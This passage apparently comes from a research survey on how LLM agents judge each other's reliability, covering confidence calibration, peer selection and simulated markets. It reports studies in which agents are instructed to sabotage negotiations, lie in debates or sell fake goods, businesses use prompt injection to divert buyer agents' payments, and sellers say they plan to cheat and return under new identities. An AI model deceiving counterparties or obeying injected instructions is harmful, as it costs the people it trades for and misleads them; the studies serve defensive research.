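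An agent can also fail to gather evidence about any peer but its first choice. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had an agent delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent saw both peers' records before each choice. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, and in many of the 30 runs that peer was the less accurate one.

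This was a hard test because even an agent that gave each peer 25 questions would see the worse peer do at least as well as the better one more than a quarter of the time. An agent that settles on one peer after a few rounds has almost no evidence, and it collects no more about the peer it dropped. Prompting agents to balance trying new peers against using the best one often worked less well than choosing peers at random. The researchers got better results when they let an algorithm choose, with a bonus for peers it knew little about.

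### Learning from a peer's history

An operator can also give an agent its peers' past answers and train it to use them. *Epistemic Context Learning* first trained small models in the ordinary way, by rewarding correct final answers. The models saw five earlier questions with answers from two peers, one always right and one always wrong, then a new question with both peers' answers.

To test whether the trained models used the history, the researchers swapped the peers' reliability on the new question, so that a model relying on the history would follow the wrong peer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could read the peers' reasoning scored 86.5% on maths problems before the swap and 81.1% after it, so it was mostly ignoring the history. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%. It had learned to pick the more convincing of the answers it was shown.

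The next experiment split the task in two. The model first read only the history and named the most reliable peer. It then saw the new question, the peers' answers and its own summary of the history, but not the history. During training, it received one reward for naming the right peer and another for the right answer. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 86.5% to 100%. Adding the reward for naming the right peer without splitting the task lowered accuracy, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

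Larger models could use the method without training. One test gave them four peers from different model families: Gemini 3 Flash, which was by far the strongest, and small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. On very hard science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 90% when it saw only the peers' current answers and 95% when it first had to use the peers' history to name the most reliable one. The test had only 40 questions, so the difference was two questions. When Gemini 3 Flash was itself the model being tested, it scored lower with the method than without it. The researchers suspect that the Gemini models gained little because the strong peer had the same knowledge as they did. An agent may therefore learn most from a reliable peer whose model differs from its own.

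Relying on a record has a cost when the record stops being a good guide. In another test, on exam questions, one peer had always been right and three had always been wrong. The researchers then made the trusted peer wrong and one of the others right:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Trusted peer stays right | Trusted peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
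| GPT-5 mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini gained 11.1 percentage points from its peers when their track record remained accurate and lost 38.9 when it did not. Relying on the record would therefore help on average if it remained accurate more than 78% of the time. After five right answers out of five, the counting rule from the theory section gives an estimate of 6/7, or 86%, so Gemini's reliance was reasonable given that record. GPT-5 mini gained less, but when the trusted peer began giving wrong answers, it did no worse than it would have alone. An unannounced model update could cause the same reversal, and it would harm an agent like Gemini far more than one like GPT-5 mini.

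### Knowing who is reliable and acting on it

Agents can also work out whom to trust but make little use of what they learn. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five to accept, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted each other, and they carried only these scores into the next one.

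By the fifth negotiation in the main set-up, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But agents given only the scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents given none. In a set-up with one tough bargainer, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal 35.5% of the time with one kind of score. The rate rose to 66.0% when the researchers added instructions on how to use the same scores. The instructions did not significantly help when the scores were random, so without instructions the agents had failed to use much of the useful information in the real scores.

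One cause appears in the agents' reasoning. Some expected the saboteur to reject a deal and concluded that it would fail whatever they did, although the other four agents could have passed it without the saboteur. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate trust scores but benefited less from their scores than the Grok agents did from theirs.

Sarker and colleagues also ran some negotiations in which the saboteur's model came from a different developer than the other agents' models. Across these and the single-model runs, agents identified a Gemini saboteur in 97% to 99% of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89% to 96%. How well an agent learns whom to distrust therefore depends partly on the speaker's model.

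Robinson and colleagues found a similar gap in their agents, which often followed advice they had scored as harmful. Besides shopping, the agents had to find a safe download among real malware sites and choose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw. Without advice, the six models averaged between 67% and 74% across the tasks. Misleading advice lowered their success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the malware task but only 10 on the coding task.

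The researchers tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a "vigilance harness", a program that keeps the adviser's words away from the part of the system that judges the advised action. One call to the model extracts the action, another scores it from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. The program then updates its estimate that the adviser is helpful, λ, using the score v:

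P(helpful) = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × [P(helpful) − λ]

If the two actions differ, the agent follows the adviser only if λ exceeds the agent's estimate of its own success rate. Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and the agent scores an advised action at 0.54, the average for good advice. P(helpful) is then 0.77, and λ rises to 0.57. An agent that expects to succeed 70% of the time on its own would still ignore the adviser.

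The average results fit this example. The harness raised success by 36.4 points under bad advice and lowered it by 17.2 under good advice, leaving agents within about five points of their unadvised performance in both cases. It protected agents mainly by making them rely on themselves. If failures are equally harmful in both cases, the harness is worth using when more than about 32% of advisers are misleading. The prompt warning raised success by 18.1 points under bad advice and lowered it by 15.6 under good advice, so its threshold is about 46%. An operator that does not know how common misleading advisers are cannot tell whether either remedy will help.

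### A lone liar and a lone witness

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show why no single level of suspicion works everywhere. In the first, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it knows only through reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout sees part of this world, and their views overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision, and nobody warns the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The listener can still identify the liar because the false reports eventually contradict those of other scouts.

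As the lying scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with two rules, one that averages every report and one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the best achievable result.

In the other experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts that everyone knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that nobody else had, and these made the other option better. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is below chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

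If an operator makes its agents more sceptical of every claim, a lying scout's false report will influence them less, but they may also reject a colleague's true report of a hidden fact. Suppose the shared facts favour the first candidate by 3 to 1, and a colleague reports something that, at face value, favours the second by 10 to 1. A listener that believes the colleague should switch to the second candidate, at odds of 10 to 3. A listener that discounts every unsupported claim, and so counts this one as only 2 to 1, stays with the wrong candidate at odds of 3 to 2. More trusting agents would accept the hidden fact, but they would also accept the scout's lie.

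In both cases, one speaker disagrees with the rest, so an agent that only counts votes cannot tell a liar from an honest speaker who saw something the others did not. It helps to consider what the others could have seen. Two honest scouts who saw the same road as the liar have independent evidence that its report is false. But if three group members never saw the decisive fact, they have no evidence against it, and they agree mostly because they all know the same other facts.

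Disbelief is not the only cause of the low group scores. An agent may also never mention its fact, or mention it without pressing the point. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that disclosing evidence and using it are separate bottlenecks in groups of this kind. Its deciding model also gave more weight to facts tagged as held by more members. Anthropic reports only the final votes, which do not distinguish disbelief from a failure to share or press a fact.

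Both experiments used only Claude models, and the scouts were scripts, so the results cannot show whether a Claude agent would recognise a lie from a GPT agent or believe a Gemini agent that had the decisive fact.

### What models say about trust and what they do

It would be easier to ask an agent how much it trusts another. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested whether the answers match behaviour. They tried to build trust between two agents with a short friendly chat, a prewritten conversation or a system prompt describing an existing relationship. They then measured trust in three ways:

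- The agent answered 18 questions adapted from a psychological scale for close relationships, such as whether its partner was dependable.
- It decided how much of a budget, up to $100,000, to invest with its partner in games where the partner could keep the money.
- Its partner tried to change its answer to a contentious question, using the same argument however the researchers had built trust.

Both agents in a pair always ran on the same model, which was GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Every way of building trust made the agents easier to persuade, even though the chats had nothing to do with the questions and the arguments did not change. This looks like over-crediting, because a friendly conversation gives no evidence that a later claim is true. The methods that raised questionnaire scores most were often not the ones that changed behaviour most. Correlations between the kinds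 of measure ranged from low to strongly negative.

Measures of behaviour also disagreed with each other. Combining a chat with a trusting system prompt worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. An agent might reasonably accept someone's argument and still refuse to hand over its money. The correlations compare ways of building trust, averaged over three models that are now old, so a current agent's stated trust in a particular partner may still help predict how it will treat that partner.

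Other experiments give mixed results. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found little relationship between the responsibility agents assigned for decisions and how far they compromised. But in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, agents' acceptance rate for acceptable proposals was 9 to 40 percentage points higher when they had given the partner a high score rather than a low one. Those scores came from a record of the partner's conduct, whereas the trust in Buyl and colleagues' study came from friendly talk or an invented relationship.

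To measure credibility calibration, a researcher has to record separately how often the speaker is right, what probability the listener gives its claims, and what the listener then does. For example, if an agent follows bad advice that it has scored as harmful, better information about the adviser may not help, but a better rule for using that information could.

None of these experiments varied both a partner's record and its developer label. Chen's game could be changed slightly to do this, with D keeping the same schedule of right and wrong answers but appearing as Claude in some runs and as GPT or Gemini in others. Any difference in checking would then come from the name. Running the game for longer would show whether agents stop relying on the name once they have seen D's record.

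## Measurements of stated confidence and of how well models predict each other's errors

An agent that encounters another developer's model for the first time has no record of its accuracy, but can ask how confident it is in an answer. A reply of "I am 95% sure" helps only if the model is right more often when it says 95% than when it gives a lower number.

### What a stated confidence is worth

Suppose speakers A and B both state 90% confidence in every claim they make, but A is right 88% of the time and B 60%. A listener that knows this should treat each of A's claims as 88% likely to be true and each of B's as 60% likely.

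A single correction for both speakers would fail. If A and B make the same number of claims, 74% of all the claims are true, which is too low for A and too high for B. If the listener loses 1 point for each check and 5 for accepting a false claim, it should check any claim it considers less than 80% likely to be true. With a separate correction for each speaker, it accepts A's claims and checks B's. If it uses the shared figure of 74%, it checks everything and loses 1 point on each of A's claims, instead of the average of 0.6 it would lose by accepting them.

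Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. A researcher groups claims by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Discrimination, a separate quality, is the speaker's tendency to be more confident in its true claims than in its false ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 means stated confidence does not help tell true claims from false ones, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

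A third speaker, C, shows why the difference matters:

| Speaker | Stated confidence | Share right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every claim | 88% | 2 points | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on every claim | 60% | 30 points | 0.50 |
| C | 95% on half, 85% on the other half | 90% and 30% | 30 points | 0.81 |

B and C have the same average confidence, accuracy and calibration error, but C is more useful. A listener that knows C's record can accept the claims marked 95% and check those marked 85%, for an average loss of 0.75 per claim. With B it has to check every claim, for a loss of 1 per claim. With enough past claims, a listener can correct a speaker's calibration but not its discrimination, because when a speaker gives every claim the same confidence, the listener can't use those numbers to tell which claims are more likely to be true.

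### Confidence before and during a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so a listener cannot assume that a newer model gives better estimates.

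In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine paid contracts in a row. Solving a task earned $1, failing it cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. On average, a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing, and one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts.

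GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much choosier and was accepting about half of the time by the fifth contract, which raised its profits. Its stated probabilities of success fell far less than its acceptance rate, so a listener relying on them would have missed most of what it had learned.

All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so the decisions were not the best available. The models fit Mittal's description of the honest overclaimer, but some became more cautious after being penalized for a few failures, so penalties may sometimes deter such an agent after all.

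The third experiment used 499 longer tasks that required agents to fix problems in real software. After each step, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their estimates separated the two better at first, but later did so worse than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models got better at separating them as they worked. Several Sonnet models also improved significantly when they reviewed their finished answer and gave a final estimate.

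A client that hires an agent might therefore learn more by asking about the finished work than by asking halfway through. The difference depends on the model, and the newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, already have successors.

### What discussion does to confidence

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten agents answer hard maths and exam questions over three rounds. All ten agents in a team ran on the same small model, from Alibaba, Meta or Mistral. Each agent gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, and from the second round on it saw its peers' answers, reasoning and confidence.

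In the worst case, agents running Mistral's Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1 on maths problems after seeing their peers' work, and were right 14.4% of the time. When the same agents revised their answers without seeing any peers' work, they reported 97.9 and were right 37.3% of the time. Discussion therefore made them much less accurate, but it did not cause their high confidence.

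Confidence had little room to rise, because 79% to 96% of the first-round scores, depending on the model, were exactly 100. The scores were also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, since their correlation with correctness was between 0.02 and 0.17.

Discussion made the confidence even less informative. In all six combinations of model and question set, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after discussion than after agents had worked alone. On the exam questions, for example, the Qwen model's gap was 1.4 points after discussion and 4.2 after working alone. In a control experiment, Bertalanič and Fortuna showed agents reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' work, and the gap shrank by about as much (to 0.7 points for Qwen). This casts doubt on their explanation that the gap shrinks because agents give in to their peers.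 Having more text to read, whatever its subject, may be enough to make a small model's confidence less informative.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of three, five or seven agents debate for up to five rounds. The agents ran on open-weight models from several developers. Average confidence rose from the first round to the last by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one.

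By the last round, confidence had reached 89.3 in the wrong debates and 93.1 in the right ones. Subtracting the increases gives starting values of about 79 and 88, so the gap fell from about nine points to four. Confidence rose less in the right debates partly because it started higher and had less room to rise. But the odds implied by these values also rose slightly more in the wrong debates, by a factor of about 2.2 compared with 1.9.

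A listener that can choose when to ask should get each speaker's answer and confidence before the speakers read each other's messages. If an agent changes its answer late in a discussion and reports higher confidence, the increase is only weak evidence that the new answer is right. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, the confidence of agents that switched answers rose by 10.6 points when the debate ended with the right answer and by 7.4 points when it ended with a wrong one.

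### Training agents to state and use confidence

A developer can also train a model to give more honest numbers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, did this with a small Qwen model and a small Llama model, using a reward that depends on the stated confidence w, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

reward = log(w) if the answer is right, and log(1 − w) if it is wrong

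A model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.67 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and −0.98 for 0.9. Training also rewarded the model for right answers in debates where it could see the other agents' confidence, which encouraged it to learn when to follow a more confident peer.

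The researchers then had five copies of the trained model debate for five rounds. To vary the starting answers, they drew ten and chose five that included as many different ones as possible. The combination was 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote across the question sets. Ordinary debate without these changes was often less accurate than the vote.

Training on confidence accounts for only part of this gain. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to pick the best answer in a debate without rewarding honest confidence. With the same varied starting answers, models trained with that reward scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points.

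The paper gives a mathematical reason why confidence can help. If copies of one model give every answer equal weight, debate does not change their expected accuracy, as in the model by Choi and colleagues described earlier. If they give more weight to confident answers, and those answers are right more often, accuracy should rise. Bertalanič and Fortuna's correlations suggest that, before training, the same two models are barely more likely to be right when they are confident.

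The benefit may not carry over to agents from different developers. The copies in these debates had all learned the same scale, so a 7 from one meant about the same as a 7 from another. An agent on another developer's model would not have learned that scale, so it would need a correction like the ones for speakers A and B to interpret the copies' scores.

### Judging another model's answers

The listener could also ignore the speaker's confidence and estimate for itself whether the answer is right. This would be a poor strategy if a model had special access to its own uncertainty. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested for such access by training Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which exam questions each of them had answered correctly.

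Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct when both models could see the question and the full answer. Qwen was the stronger model, answering 83.5% of the questions correctly compared with Llama's 78.3%, so it could identify wrong answers more often.

The researchers then hid the answer to remove this advantage. Llama's predictions about itself were now right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues take this near-tie as evidence that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. The comparison is weak, though, because always predicting that Llama would be right would have scored about as well, so neither model showed much ability to predict Llama's errors from the question alone.

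A stronger result comes from giving one model many other models' records. Xiao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, on graded answers from eight models. They compared its judgements with those of the speakers themselves, which they got by asking each speaker whether its answer was right and reading off the probability it gave to "yes":

| Speaker | Calibration error: speaker | Calibration error: outside model | AUROC: speaker | AUROC: outside model |
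|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 20.0 points | 2.5 points | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4.2 points | 1.7 points | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.4 points | 2.9 points | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The outside model had seen graded answers from Llama but none from Phi-3-mini or Qwen 3 32B. It was far better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, although Llama has almost nine times as many parameters. It added little to Qwen 3 32B's own ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. So a listener may be able to use one speaker's stated confidence with little adjustment but do better by ignoring another's.

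The comparison is uneven because the outside model was trained for this task and the speakers were not. But training on several models' graded answers also worked better than training on a model's own answers alone. When the researchers trained the small Qwen model only on its own graded answers, it judged itself with an AUROC of 0.84. The version trained on all eight models' answers reached 0.87 on the same task.

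The outside model's training carried over to new speakers more easily than to new kinds of question. After training on exam questions, the model distinguished right from wrong trivia answers as well as one trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 10.5 points instead of 2.3. A correction based on 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 3.1 points. An operator could therefore reuse such a judge for a new kind of claim if the operator had a small sample of those claims already known to be true or false.

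The experiment also tested how much it helps a judge to know which model gave an answer. In one version, the judge saw only the question, the letter of the chosen answer and the name of the model that chose it. Removing the names during training lowered its accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.852 to 0.847, and its calibration error stayed at 3.4 points. Names helped because the judge could connect them with thousands of graded answers, a record that the agents that formed factions around family names did not have.

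These tests used questions with known answers, and the judge often had enough knowledge of the subject to spot a mistake. It would have much less information to check a shop agent's report of a refund.

### Shared errors and the value of agreement

A listener that cannot rely on one speaker's confidence may ask a second speaker and check whether the two agree. The theory section showed that the value of this agreement depends on how often both speakers make the same mistakes.

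Agreement between copies of one model can be very weak evidence that their answer is right. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, a single Qwen agent answered 57% of the exam questions correctly. The ten copies in a team mostly repeated one opinion even before any discussion, when an average of 87% of them chose the same answer. After discussion, 90% did, and the team's answer was right 61% of the time.

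Pitre and colleagues' debates included many teams that mixed models from different developers. The agents answered separately in the first round, and the debate stopped there if they all agreed. These immediate agreements were right 82% of the time, while longer debates reached the right answer 46% of the time. Across all debates the figure was about 56%, so the odds of a right answer after immediate agreement were roughly 3.7 times the overall odds.

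That is useful evidence, but it would often be stronger if the agents' errors were independent. If three agents were each right 60% of the time on four-option questions, with independent mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would be right 97% of the time when all three agreed. The comparison is rough because some of the real teams consisted of copies of one model and some questions had only two possible answers, which makes agreement on a wrong answer more likely. These debates also can't show whether mixing developers helps, because Pitre and colleagues gave mixed teams and single-model teams different questions.

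Some of the overlap between models' errors comes from questions that are hard for all of them. When Xiao and colleagues hid the answers, a judge trained on eight models' records predicted a model's success about two percentage points better than a judge trained on that model's record alone. This implies that different developers' models struggle with some of the same questions. Two models that fail on the same question can still give different wrong answers, and a listener who saw them disagree would know to check.

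In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) estimated how much to discount agreement between two agents. They used 30 pairs drawn from 14 open-weight models by Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. Each agent answered alone, read the other's reasoning and answered again.

Their method first corrects each model's confidence separately, using a sample of answers that the researchers had already marked right or wrong. It then keeps an agent's second answer only if the discussion raised that agent's confidence by more than a set amount, and otherwise goes back to the first. Finally, it combines the two agents' confidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If the agents agree:

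combined log-odds = w × (first agent's log-odds + second agent's log-odds)

If the two agents disagree, the method takes the more confident agent's answer, subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger, and multiplies the difference by w. A value of w = 1 treats the agents as independent. The researchers chose the w that best fitted a separate set of answers. It was below 1 in 118 of 120 set-ups, with a median of 0.65.

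At that value, two equally confident agents who agree count as about 1.3 independent agents. If both are 80% confident after correction, their combined confidence would be 94% if they were independent, and the discount lowers it to 86%. When agents stated their confidence in words, the discount reduced the calibration error of the combined confidence from 11.2 to 6.3 points. It did not change the final answers.

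The figure of 0.65 is the closest these studies come to measuring how much to discount agreement between agents, but it reflects more than shared errors. The agents had read each other's reasoning, so some of their agreement came from influence. The discount also removes any overconfidence that the separate corrections missed, and keeping second answers only when confidence has risen probably adds some. Discounting can even make a second agent's agreement lower the listener's confidence. If one agent is 90% confident and a second agrees at 70%, the discounted result is 88%, because the discount shrinks the first agent's evidence as well as the second's.

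The median also covers both pairs of similar models and mixed pairs, so it doesn't show how much more agreement from another developer's model should count than agreement from a second copy of the same model. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and the errors of the commercial models that a shopper's agent would typically meet may overlap more or less than those of the models tested.

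An operator can measure the overlap in errors between the agents it uses. For example, it could give two of them 200 tasks of the relevant kind, with known answers, and have them work separately. If they agree on 150 and are right on 120 of those, the operator can be 80% confident in the answers they agree on for such tasks, however sure either agent claims to be.

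## Simulations with dishonest agents, with and without reputation scores

In most of the experiments so far, the speaker gained nothing by being believed. But in a simulated market, a seller's agent earns more when a buyer's agent accepts its description, and the buyer loses money if the goods are worse than described or don't exist. The simulation records every item's true quality, so researchers can measure how often a lie works and how much it costs. Some simulations also show buyers a reputation score for each seller, to test whether buyers take a seller's past into account.

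### False credentials and fake reviews

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an early market of this kind. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that met a list of requirements, and businesses' agents answered their questions and made offers. In one experiment, some businesses added fake awards, fake customer reviews or scare stories about competitors to their descriptions. Others tried prompt injection, writing text that looked like an instruction from the buyer's own system.

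Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to mislead, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. The results are for single models rather than pairs of buyer and seller models, so they cannot show whether a buyer is easier to fool when the seller runs on another developer's model.

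Every model also accepted the first offer it received in 60% to 100% of cases. A buyer that does this hardly compares sellers' claims, and a business can win the sale by answering quickly, without lying. The market had no ratings, and the agents did not learn from earlier purchases.

### Markets with ratings

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) adds reputation scores. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest agent runs some of the sellers under separate names. All of its cars are in poor condition, but it advertises them as better, in varied writing styles. In each round, a buyer sees up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation score, and can buy at most one car.

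After a sale, the buyer can vote on whether the description was accurate. A seller's score is the share of positive votes among its last ten, and a new seller starts at 0.8. When one of the dishonest agent's sellers falls below 0.3, the agent replaces it with a seller under a new name, which also starts at 0.8.

A buyer that believes a misleading description can lose a lot of money. A car's value is its quality, from 0.1 to 1, multiplied by $50,000, so a car in poor condition is worth $5,000. A buyer that pays $45,000 for it because the description suggests mint condition loses $40,000.

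All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When three of the twelve sellers were dishonest, they took less than 5% of revenue, whichever model the buyers used. When nine were dishonest, they took 10% to 17%, far less than if the buyers had chosen at random, so the buyers were rejecting most of the false listings. The buyers also traded less, making about six bids per round instead of ten.

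The buyers could have done better by using the scores. Honest sellers had nearly perfect scores, while dishonest sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this gap systematically. Similarly, the models tested by Ashkinaze and colleagues barely favoured the more reliable of two news sites. Karten and colleagues also ran markets with hidden scores but published results only for visible ones, so it is unclear whether the scores helped at all. In a market with Gemini buyers and six dishonest sellers, telling the buyers to weigh price, description and reputation together reduced the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30%.

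Buyer agents running Sonnet and GPT bought more from dishonest sellers than those running Gemini did. Gemini wrote all the listings, so the Gemini buyers may have been better at spotting lies in their own model's prose, or more careful in general. Repeating the experiment with sellers running another model would distinguish between these explanations.

### Dishonest instructions

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models from OpenAI and DeepSeek in the same market. They ran three markets, each with 100 agents running on one model and trading second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. They then made copies of each market, switched the same 20 agents in each copy to the model they wanted to test, and ran the copies for seven more days. The 20 agents had either ordinary instructions, which told them to be truthful, or extra instructions to get money from other agents in ways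 such as selling goods they did not own.

The table shows how many of the deals agreed by these sellers went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated:

| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Dishonest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
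| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

A buyer's agent that knew only that a seller's model came from OpenAI could have inferred little about the model's honesty. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically under ordinary instructions, but when told to cheat, GPT-5.4 did so far more than GPT-5.5. The operator's instructions mattered as much as the model, and a buyer's agent normally can't see them.

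Many of the false claims agents made under ordinary instructions were probably careless. All five models sometimes promised the same item to more than one buyer. Giving the agents a target and a deadline raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107, although nobody had told them to break any rules.

Buyers could inspect goods at a meeting, but the inspection tool only returned the quality recorded with the seller's listing, so it did not verify the item itself. Of 16,396 inspections, 16,357 returned a value within the range that the seller had advertised. When dishonest sellers were present, inspections in 38 deals returned a lower quality than advertised. Buyers usually acted on these warnings, cancelling 31 of the deals and completing six.

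Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that every inspection exposed the problem and the buyer refused the goods. Dishonest instructions had raised a seller's average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 in the original results, but raised them only from $17.65 to $18.18 in the recalculation. A working inspection would therefore have removed nearly all the profit from cheating.

False claims about reputation had no visible effect. In the three original markets, 282 such claims reached other agents, and none of those agents responded. Anyone could look up a trader's real ratings, but the study does not establish whether the agents checked the ratings or just ignored the claims.

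### Ratings backed by a deposit

A seller can also put money behind a claim. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, compared a market that had only ratings with one that also let sellers offer a warranty. A seller decides whether to make a good or a poor product, and how to advertise it. If it offers a warranty on a product advertised as good, it deposits $8. A buyer that receives a poor product can challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit. Prices are fixed, which gives the seller these profits per sale:

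| What the seller does | No challenge | Successful challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | – |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | – |
| Sells a poor product as good | $6 | −$2 |

Without a warranty, lying always earns the most on a single sale. With a warranty, a lie earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, where p is the chance of a challenge, so honesty pays better once p is above 25%. The buyer has good reason to challenge, because being deceived costs it $4 and a successful challenge earns it $7 after the fee.

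Fake sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run with ratings alone to 14.0 with warranties. Total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the fake share fell from about 13% to 3%. Sellers' total profit also rose. Sellers could still cheat without offering a warranty, which may explain some of the remaining fakes.

The researchers also asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans before they acted. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. On average, 63% planned to return under a new identity and 43% planned to cheat before the first ratings appeared. These figures measure stated plans rather than actual fraud, and the questions may have suggested some of those plans.

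Warranties worked less well when sellers received messages about a price war, reducing fakes only from an average of 9.8 per run to 8.0. When the messages were about higher platform fees or debt, warranties reduced fakes to between 0 and 1. In all the ratings-only markets where sellers exchanged messages, fakes were far below the original 45.8, so the amount of cheating depends heavily on the set-up. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times.

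### A dishonest member in a debate

An agent from another developer may notice mistakes that the rest of its team shares, but it may also be dishonest. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, June 2026) measured both effects. Three agents answered a problem separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own in four further rounds. Some teams had three copies of one model. In others, an agent running a different model replaced one copy, and it was either honest or instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer.

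The table shows the final accuracy of the original model's agents, excluding the outsider's answers. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the chance of dishonesty above which adding an outsider lowers expected accuracy.

| Original model, outsider and task | No outsider | Honest outsider | Dishonest outsider | Break-even chance of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, hard maths | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 59% |
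| GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B, hard maths | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, Gemma 2B, easier maths | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 34% |

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, an honest outsider adds 29.3 points and a dishonest one removes 20.0, so adding an outsider breaks even when the chance that it is dishonest is 29.3/(29.3 + 20.0), or 59%. Part of the gain probably comes from the outsider being better at maths, not just different. The GPT-4.1 row mixes two model families, both made by OpenAI.

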